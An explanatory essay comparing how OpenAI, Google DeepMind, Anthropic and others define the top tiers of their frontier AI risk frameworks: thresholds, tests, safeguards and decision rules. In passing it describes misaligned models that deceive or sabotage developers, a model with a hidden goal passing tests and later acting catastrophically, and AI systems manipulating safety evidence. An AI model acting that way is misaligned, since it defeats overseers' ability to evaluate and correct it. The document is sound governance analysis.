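# Why the highest tiers of AI companies' risk frameworks are the most vaguely defined

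## What is a risk tier, and what does it mean for one to be vague?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which abilities would make its models dangerous and which protections it will have ready once a model has them. Most frameworks sort the danger into tiers, and the protections should get stronger as the danger grows. A lower tier might cover a model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon, and a higher tier might cover a model that can help an expert invent a new one. Companies describe the lower tiers in much more detail than the upper ones. Anthropic (2026), which published the first of these policies, says it spelled out its early levels and intentionally left the later ones "largely undefined".

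For the first few years this had little practical effect, because no model came near the top tier. Then, on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its highest tier for cyberattack. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models.

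### If a model can do X

Each framework grew out of a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the company goes further with it. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment. It was meant to address the problem that a company has to write its policy before the risks exist. Nobody has to predict when dangerous models will arrive, so people who expect them next year and people who expect them in twenty years can agree to the same promise. The company also doesn't have to pay for heavy protections while its models are still harmless.

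Anthropic also wanted a "forcing function" inside the company, so that staff who hope to launch a model have to finish the safeguards first. That only works if the "then" half describes the safeguards at least roughly, so that teams know what to build.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first policy that September. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarized the promise as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the company would pause if it could not get those measures ready before its models reached the next level.

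OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy.

Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, so they have to describe a danger that the model does not yet pose. OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

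### Three vocabularies

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical. A model is High if its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if they could open a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

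Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term Critical Capability Level (CCL). To set a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow each one. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves CCLs for the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for less extreme risks.

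Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards, whereas CCLs are sets of abilities. ASL-3, for example, is a stricter set of protections than ASL-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term only for protections that the company already maintains. For more capable models, Anthropic now lists thresholds and, for each, the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. It recommends these to the whole industry but does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

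| Company | First version | Current version | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for existing protections only |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 15, 2025) | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) |

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three and may soon change. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but its *Safety* news page showed no new version as of November 9.

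### Which dangers count

All three companies set thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Automated research is a worry partly because it could make every other danger arrive faster than anyone can prepare for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's current list doesn't include one.

Another danger is a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and might deceive them or sabotage their work. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger. Google DeepMind merged it with automated research in version 3.1 of its framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter Frontier Risk. OpenAI has no tier specifically for misalignment, but it asks for safeguards against it when a model has dangerous abilities and can act on its own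 for long periods.

The frameworks leave everyday harms to other policies. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's figures are easier to apply, but they only define the kind of event the company wants to prevent, not how likely that event has to become before the company must act.

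### The five parts of a tier

To guide anyone, a tier needs a threshold, a test, safeguards, a standard for judging whether those safeguards are sufficient, and a decision rule. OpenAI's High tier for biological and chemical weapons has all five.

The threshold describes what a model must be able to do to enter the tier. Here, the model must meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

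The test is how the company finds out whether a model fits the description. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model knows. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower work, such as probing by human experts or wet-lab studies.

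Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft of the model, or harmful action by the model itself. Against misuse, OpenAI's examples include:

- training the model to refuse, and to keep refusing when users try to trick it (a "jailbreak");
- monitoring that catches the users who get through anyway;
- limiting access to people the company has reason to trust.

The High tier calls for security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the company's restrictions. Companies often describe this protection with a scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attacker the defenses should stop. SL5 should stop even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions, and RAND has called it "currently not possible".

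The standard of sufficiency sets how well the safeguards must work and how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI staff compile a report that matches each plausible route to harm with a safeguard, gives evidence of how well that safeguard works, and assesses the remaining risk. The safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The decision rule specifies who decides and what happens after each finding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee, and the model is not released until the safeguards pass.

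### Blank, loose, or up to someone

Even with all five parts in place, an outsider could not tell from the text alone whether OpenAI may release a given model. People may call a tier vague because the company left a part blank, worded it loosely, or left the question to someone's judgment. A company that addresses one of these complaints may not address the others.

OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for its High tier but none for its Critical tier. The Critical tier instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. Read literally, this rule is stricter than anything in the High tier, so a tier can leave its safeguards unspecified without being lax. But nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside, can tell what would allow work to start again.

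Loose wording is harder to spot, because the sentence looks complete. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" is essentially meaningless, since it would suit any level of danger equally well. That criticism is fair to the phrase on its own, but OpenAI does add an appendix of possible safeguards and ways to measure them, though it warns readers not to treat the examples as a definitive checklist. Anthropic's equivalent is the "strong argument" it wants developers to make, and the company admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

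Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In METR's survey, Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that the understanding of these risks is still young and a company needs room to adapt. The developers xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easy to check but may measure the wrong thing.

A risk tier depends on judgment when the framework names a person or committee to decide instead of giving a criterion. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using both evaluations and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk. Frontier Risk similarly criticizes Google DeepMind's framework for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

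In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve each one beforehand. The drawback is that an outsider may know exactly who will decide, and when, and still be unable to predict or check the decision. Better wording does little to fix this, and who sits on the committee and who else sees the evidence matter more.

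Often the complaints overlap. "Sufficiently minimize" is loose, so someone has to interpret it, and OpenAI gives that job to the Safety Advisory Group.

### When the wording is exact and the test is missing

A company could define a threshold exactly and still be unable to use it. An if-then commitment depends on a fact about the model, but the company can act only on what it finds out. If no evaluation can tell a model just above the line from one just below it, the commitment may never take effect, or it takes effect when somebody decides that the model has crossed the line. OpenAI recognizes this problem in principle, since it sets up tiers for a danger only if the danger is measurable. The danger must also be plausible, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

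Its Critical tier for self-improving AI shows how hard that condition is to meet. Under one definition, a model qualifies if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The fraction is exact, but OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Nobody could confirm it until those months had passed, yet the tier requires safeguards during development. The alternative definition, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give earlier warning, but it doesn't include a numerical threshold.

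Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also contains a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR had access to extensive private data from the company when it assessed whether Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but on whether they had crossed the threshold it went no further than "plausible". METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it showed.

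For biological weapons, the difficulty is showing that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

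When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had reached a tier's threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which it could do because it had already defined them. A company with the same doubt about a tier whose safeguards are undefined must either stop or continue with the protections it has.

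## What do the highest capability thresholds say?

At the top tiers, companies have written out the threshold more fully than the other four parts of a tier. For weapons and cyberattack, the top thresholds are mostly about as specific as the ones below them. Anthropic's top weapons threshold is more precise than its lower one, and OpenAI's top cyberattack threshold is at least as specific as its lower one. Google DeepMind's thresholds are vague at every level. The table summarizes each threshold, with the companies' own phrases in quotation marks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

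| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | CBRN Tracked Capability Level: "significant but not severe harm" | People with "basic technical backgrounds" make non-novel weapons |
| Weapons, top | Critical: an expert develops a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model completes the whole process alone | CBRN uplift level 1: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The model substitutes for "scarce human expertise" in making novel weapons |
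| Cyberattack, lower | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None | None |
| Cyberattack, top | Critical: unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or "novel strategies" from a high-level goal | Cyber uplift level 1: "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can help a novice create a known threat, while its Critical threshold requires that a model enable an expert to develop a new and "highly dangerous" one. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new Class A agent, its term for the group of biological agents that most worries the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI describes these agents as deadly and easy to transmit, and warns that spreading the ability to make new ones could cause millions of deaths.

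A model also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". The threat doesn't have to be new in this case, because OpenAI includes agents that governments already regulate.

The second route is clearer, because a model that needs a scientist to step in hasn't done the work alone. "Highly dangerous" and "novel" are more open to interpretation. OpenAI compares the danger to that of a Class A agent, which gives readers a known level, but offers no similar reference point for novelty. An agent might count as novel because nobody has made anything like it, or because it differs from a familiar one in a single respect.

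OpenAI also gives no baseline for Critical, whereas for High it uses the tools of 2021. A model at Critical must "enable an expert", but experts can do a good deal without help. If a model cuts an expert's work from five years to one, it is unclear whether it enabled the result or only sped it up. OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly answer this. They cover outcomes that the same kind of person could not have achieved with older tools at the same scale or for the same cost, so a large saving might count as enabling the result.

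But the High threshold also uses vague terms. OpenAI doesn't say how much help is "meaningful", and someone with a "basic relevant technical background" could be a second-year biology student or a laboratory technician.

Anthropic's lower threshold closely resembles OpenAI's High. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy it. Anthropic doesn't define either phrase further.

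Anthropic thinks the main barrier to developing new weapons is currently a shortage of human experts, so it sets its higher threshold at the point where a model can "functionally substitute" for them. In its example, a well-resourced team uses the model for the whole job, from designing the agent to deploying it. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

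Four footnotes give these words a size:

- The weapon could cause an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19, or worse.
- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs.
- The comparison is with a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.

Three of the four are examples, not limits, so people could still disagree about a borderline model, but they would be disagreeing about something fairly definite. They wouldn't have to guess whether "well-resourced" means a handful of amateurs or a superpower's weapons program. The hardest remaining word to interpret is "substitute", because a model might replace a specialist's technical knowledge long before it can replace their judgment in noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Anthropic counts a model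 as a substitute if the team could finish the whole job without the specialist. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern".

Google DeepMind mostly describes how much worse the consequences would be, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe something that a model can do, or that a person can do with its help. A model reaches Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, in reference scenarios, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures the additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, but its framework doesn't include the reference scenarios.

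You calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the yearly chance of it by one percentage point. The additional expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If "at severe scale" refers to the attack, the model has probably reached the threshold, since OpenAI, for one, treats thousands of deaths as severe. If it refers to the expected harm, 100 deaths may not be enough. Google DeepMind puts no number on "severe", so its framework doesn't settle which reading is right.

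Google DeepMind hasn't defined a level 2 for any kind of misuse, though the name "level 1" suggests there is one. Its highest weapons threshold concerns people with limited resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic set their top thresholds at models that help well-funded experts create something new, but Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for such models.

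The detail that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 concerns a level below the highest one. The new Tracked Capability Level for CBRN weapons covers the same people and kind of scenarios as the level above it, but the result is a "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The two thresholds differ mainly in the size of the harm, and the company gives no figure for where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Anyone unsure whether a model has reached the upper level will have the same trouble with the lower one.

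The three companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for its High tier is the tools of 2021, Anthropic's for novel weapons is the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's is no generative AI. All three are better than comparing each model with the one before it, because a company that did that could release a long series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, and never find a meaningful increase.

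### Cyberattack

OpenAI puts a model in the High tier for cyberattack if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. OpenAI says a model could do this either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have strengthened their defenses, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

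A model with access to tools reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about) and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The Critical threshold is in some ways more tightly defined than the High threshold. A model can reach Critical by only two routes. OpenAI also lists two routes to High, but it introduces them with the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could count too.

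Still, "many" is a serious problem because it could mean a dozen systems or several thousand, and OpenAI doesn't specify what share the model would have to break. The company's description of the danger behind this threshold refers to exploits "for all software", which would be a much higher bar. The threshold also requires exploits "of all severity levels". On a strict reading, a model that found only the most serious flaws wouldn't meet it, which is almost certainly not what OpenAI intends.

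"Novel" is easier to apply here than to biological weapons, at least for the first route, because a zero-day is new by definition. For the second route, OpenAI mentions new methods of command and control, which is how attackers direct the machines they have taken over. It is less clear whether familiar techniques used in an unfamiliar order would count as a novel strategy.

The two tiers differ partly in whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", and OpenAI defines neither term. Even if it did, the meaning of "hardened" would change over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, calls it "inherently difficult" to set clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk. New flaws keep appearing while defenders patch old ones, and an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice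 later. A model that could break into hardened systems in 2026 might fail against the hardened systems of 2028. OpenAI could tie the comparison to a date, as it did for novices and biological weapons, but neither of its cyber thresholds includes one.

The report also points out that the same abilities serve attackers and defenders. A model that finds unknown flaws for a criminal can also find them for the company that needs to fix them. This doesn't make OpenAI's threshold less clear, because the threshold describes what the model can do, not who uses it. But a company that knows its model has reached the threshold still knows little about whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

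OpenAI has restated the Critical threshold in simpler terms. When it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this tier, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention". Someone who steps in twice during a week-long operation has intervened but hasn't guided each step, so the newer phrase describes a lower threshold. It may just be a paraphrase for general readers.

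Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber" after OpenAI published its current framework. He noted that cyberattack is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI wrongly places a model below the cyber threshold, it may also be late in protecting itself against the model's own harmful actions.

The wording gives good reason for the worry. The High threshold is vague, because almost any useful hacking tool removes some bottleneck, and "operationally relevant" excludes little beyond flaws that no attacker would bother with. The Critical threshold is set very high. A model that could break into one country's power grid, but only with regular help from a skilled operator, could do enormous damage and still miss both routes to Critical, because it attacks one system and doesn't work alone. It would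 probably share the High tier with a model that automates attacks on ordinary company networks.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The company doesn't specify a type of attacker or target, although it specifies the attackers' resources for CBRN weapons. The word "sufficient" adds little, because only the resulting harm determines whether the help is sufficient.

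Google DeepMind's description has the advantage that it covers any route to severe harm and doesn't depend on today's methods. OpenAI's could miss a model that causes severe harm in a way nobody thought to write down, and it may go out of date as attacks and defenses change. But engineers can't learn from Google DeepMind's threshold what ability to look for. They need the company's threat scenarios and internal warning levels for that, and so does anyone who wants to check their conclusion.

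Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, so it has no higher and lower tiers of cyber risk to compare for vagueness. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under its threshold for automated research, although it is concerned about any field in which faster research could threaten international security, which might include cyberattack. If one of its models matched Astra's hacking ability, that alone wouldn't cross any threshold in the table.

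### Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, released in April 2026, has unusually testable cyber thresholds. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta runs harder tests and treats the model as High until they are finished. It stays High if, for example, it can take over a realistic corporate network without setting off the standard alarms. Meta doesn't set a harder test for its top tier, Critical. A model is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't reduce the risk. So Meta could rate a model that helps experts develop a new biological weapon only High, whereas OpenAI would rate it Critical.

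Meta's safeguards for High and Critical models overlap, but those for Critical models are more heavily qualified. Both include tighter access to the model's weights. For Critical models, Meta promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach to High. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, the previous version, Meta said it would "stop development" of a Critical model whose risk it couldn't mitigate. The current version, which Meta describes as "more rigorous", omits those words from the matching sentence. It lets development proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta is more exact about releasing models above the moderate tier. In one example, a model must refuse or respond safely at least 80 percent of the time on a biological test, and 40 percent of the time under typical attempts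 to get around its safeguards.

xAI has moved toward less precise wording. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company said that it was outlining "quantitative thresholds". Six months later, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), it referred to "risk tiers" in its rules for accepting risk but didn't explain there where one tier ends and the next begins. Its safeguards include safety training, filters and encrypted weights, and it doesn't grade them by tier. xAI also states that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in several stages of a cyberattack. Amazon's policy includes provisions for accountability and for future updates, according to METR.

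Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. For a high-risk model, Microsoft requires security that can stop most cybercrime groups and insider threats, with measures such as encrypted weights and restricted access. For a critical-risk model, it requires "the highest level of security safeguards", but says these need more work and investment to be effective. The safeguards will "likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until better protections exist.

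## What safeguards do the top tiers require?

OpenAI's framework has a six-page appendix of requirements and examples for High models, but its only instruction for Critical models is to stop. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each CCL but leaves many other measures open until a model reaches it. Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every company should do.

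### OpenAI's halt clause

OpenAI's requirements for a High model depend on the danger. For biological and chemical weapons, it requires security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. For cyberattacks, it requires both of these and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against misalignment. For self-improving AI, it requires only the security controls.

The appendix illustrates what would meet these requirements. OpenAI must be able to claim that it addresses each plausible route to misuse through refusals, monitoring or limits on access. The appendix also suggests ways to test each claim. To test the monitoring, for example, OpenAI could measure how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without anyone noticing.

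To address the risk of misaligned models, OpenAI could make five claims, including that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably applies human values, or that it has no access to the tools it would need to do harm. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI doesn't specify which of these claims would be enough and relies too heavily on tests of behavior. A model with a hidden goal could behave well in every test and then, on rare occasions after release, take a catastrophic action.

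The security controls are firmer, because OpenAI lists them as practices it "will require". They include round-the-clock staff to respond to incidents, multi-factor authentication, and regular checks by outside auditors. But AI Lab Watch thinks no one can judge a company's security from principles like these, and would like OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand.

OpenAI has written no equivalent for Critical models. In all three categories, it must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI also promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness for biological and chemical weapons, which might help society cope with an attack but doesn't make the model safer. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the current version, described High and Critical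 as clear thresholds with "specific operational commitments". The halt is a specific commitment, but it doesn't describe any safeguards that engineers could build.

The Critical entry therefore leaves the safeguards unspecified, but the halt clause stops the work until OpenAI decides what to require. Without that clause, the company could keep working while it decided. Because the clause delays development for as long as there is no standard, OpenAI has a strong reason to write one early.

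OpenAI also has a reason to write an easy standard. It sets the standard itself, and the clause doesn't require it to publish the result or get an outsider's approval, so a weak standard would also end the halt. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason not to conclude that a model is Critical in the first place, and it would be judging that by thresholds that contain words like "many" and "novel".

OpenAI also doesn't say what "further development" covers. It might mean more training of the one model, or of every model that could become as capable. It might even include safety training that would make the model less dangerous. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. A separate rule mostly closes this gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Together, the two rules require OpenAI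 to write a standard and meet it before it continues.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it didn't expect to need the clause. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework.

In its September announcement, OpenAI instead described the safeguards a model like Astra would need. They had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws or run whole attacks, and they had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. A company could pursue these goals in many ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes some of the measures the company took, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. It doesn't present them as a standard for the next Critical model, and they may not suit one that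 is Critical because it can design a pathogen.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

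Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL, and the levels broadly follow RAND's scale. It recommends level 2+, its own addition to the scale, for its CCLs on CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation (a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high). Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks for staff with sensitive access and exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups.

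Google DeepMind recommends higher security levels for the two CCLs for automated AI research. It recommends level 3 for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. Level 3 may add controls that stop any one person from getting access alone. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. Level 4 may further isolate the weights and strengthen data center security.

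Google DeepMind explains each choice by weighing the danger of theft against the downsides of preventing it. States might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but defenders can automate their work too, so the company thinks the "costs to innovation" of anything above 2+ are probably not justified. It accepts them for fully automated research, because a thief with enough computing power might soon use the stolen model to build far more dangerous ones.

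For protection against theft, the highest level is no vaguer than the others, but all of them are looser than their numbers make them look. Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles behind RAND's levels but not RAND's concrete measures for each. It can also go ahead without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security "adequate", for instance because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It also stresses that the whole field must take on level 4, whether or not any company can reach it today.

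For safeguards other than security, Google DeepMind specifies a procedure. Staff choose measures such as safety training, monitoring and identity checks, then test them and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, which the company defines as an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A safety case for a model that could help with biological weapons might argue that testers rarely got past its refusals and that only a small group will have access. The company reviews the argument before releasing the model, and may revise it if later incidents cast doubt on it.

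Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may wait to choose specific measures until a model reaches the relevant level.

OpenAI defers the same choice, but it has to stop work in the meantime. Google DeepMind has no default requirement to stop development. Its review of misuse safeguards applies only to outside release. At the CCLs for AI research, the review also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. The company could therefore keep training a model that had crossed any of its CCLs before deciding on the other safeguards, provided it judged the weights secure enough.

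Google DeepMind describes safeguards in less detail for its lower tier than for its upper one. It doesn't recommend a security level for the lower tier's Tracked Capability Levels or ask for a safety case when a model reaches one.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

A table in Anthropic's current policy lists the thresholds, summarizes what Anthropic plans to do at each, and gives its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations because it thinks the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do.

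At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's plan nearly matches the recommendation for developers, which is to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will.

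Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are further apart for novel weapons. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, which would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

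In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic did not require ASL-3 security to stop state hacking programs that specifically target the company, or about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups. Protections "at least as strong" could be much stronger, but the plan doesn't commit Anthropic to that. Anthropic also says it expects to meet its own recommendations for the lower weapons threshold and for misaligned models, but it doesn't say this about novel weapons.

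Under the recommendations for automated research, a developer should be able to argue that its safeguards would hold against users backed by leading states, its own staff (including the chief executive), and the model itself. If AI systems have done much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer should consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's own plan consists mainly of projects and monitoring. The company plans to complete ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It also intends its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programs. A reader can check some of these promises, which isn't true of a "strong argument". But Anthropic could complete the security research and still be unable to keep out the attackers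 it studied.

Anthropic's 2025 policy is much more detailed about ASL-3, the tier the company was about to use. To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, such as specifying in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still within the accepted range. The security standard listed the attackers it should stop, including terrorist organizations, organized criminals and corporate spies, and Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related work. If temporary measures couldn't reduce the risk adequately, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

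In the same document, Anthropic promised more information about ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, "in a future update", but it committed to describing those safeguards before training or deploying any model that needed them. When Anthropic stopped using numbered levels for future models, it also dropped the plan to define ASL-4. It now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for models that don't exist yet, and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address.

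There is a good case for this change, because a company can complete every item on a list and still have a dangerous model if the list was wrong, while a strong argument has to address the danger itself. Anthropic's recommendation for novel weapons also gives engineers a more specific target than the old ASL-4 entry, since it describes the attackers and suggests a level of security. But outsiders can assess an argument only if they see the evidence, whereas they can check a list against what the company did.

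### Who decides what is enough

OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind must bring it to an "acceptable level", and Anthropic requires a "strong argument". None of the three frameworks defines these phrases with a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of severe harm. Meta's example of a model that responds safely 80 percent of the time shows that a company can commit to a figure, although a refusal rate doesn't directly measure harm.

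OpenAI comes closest to measuring whether safeguards are sufficient. For each deployment, staff choose a way to test each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold", which is how well the safeguard must perform. The framework gives no values for these thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence, along with the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision.

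At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate governance function" decides, but the framework doesn't identify who sits on it. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so the level of risk it accepts may depend partly on how stronger safeguards would affect innovation.

Anthropic has to explain publicly whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, only after deciding. For the industry, Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

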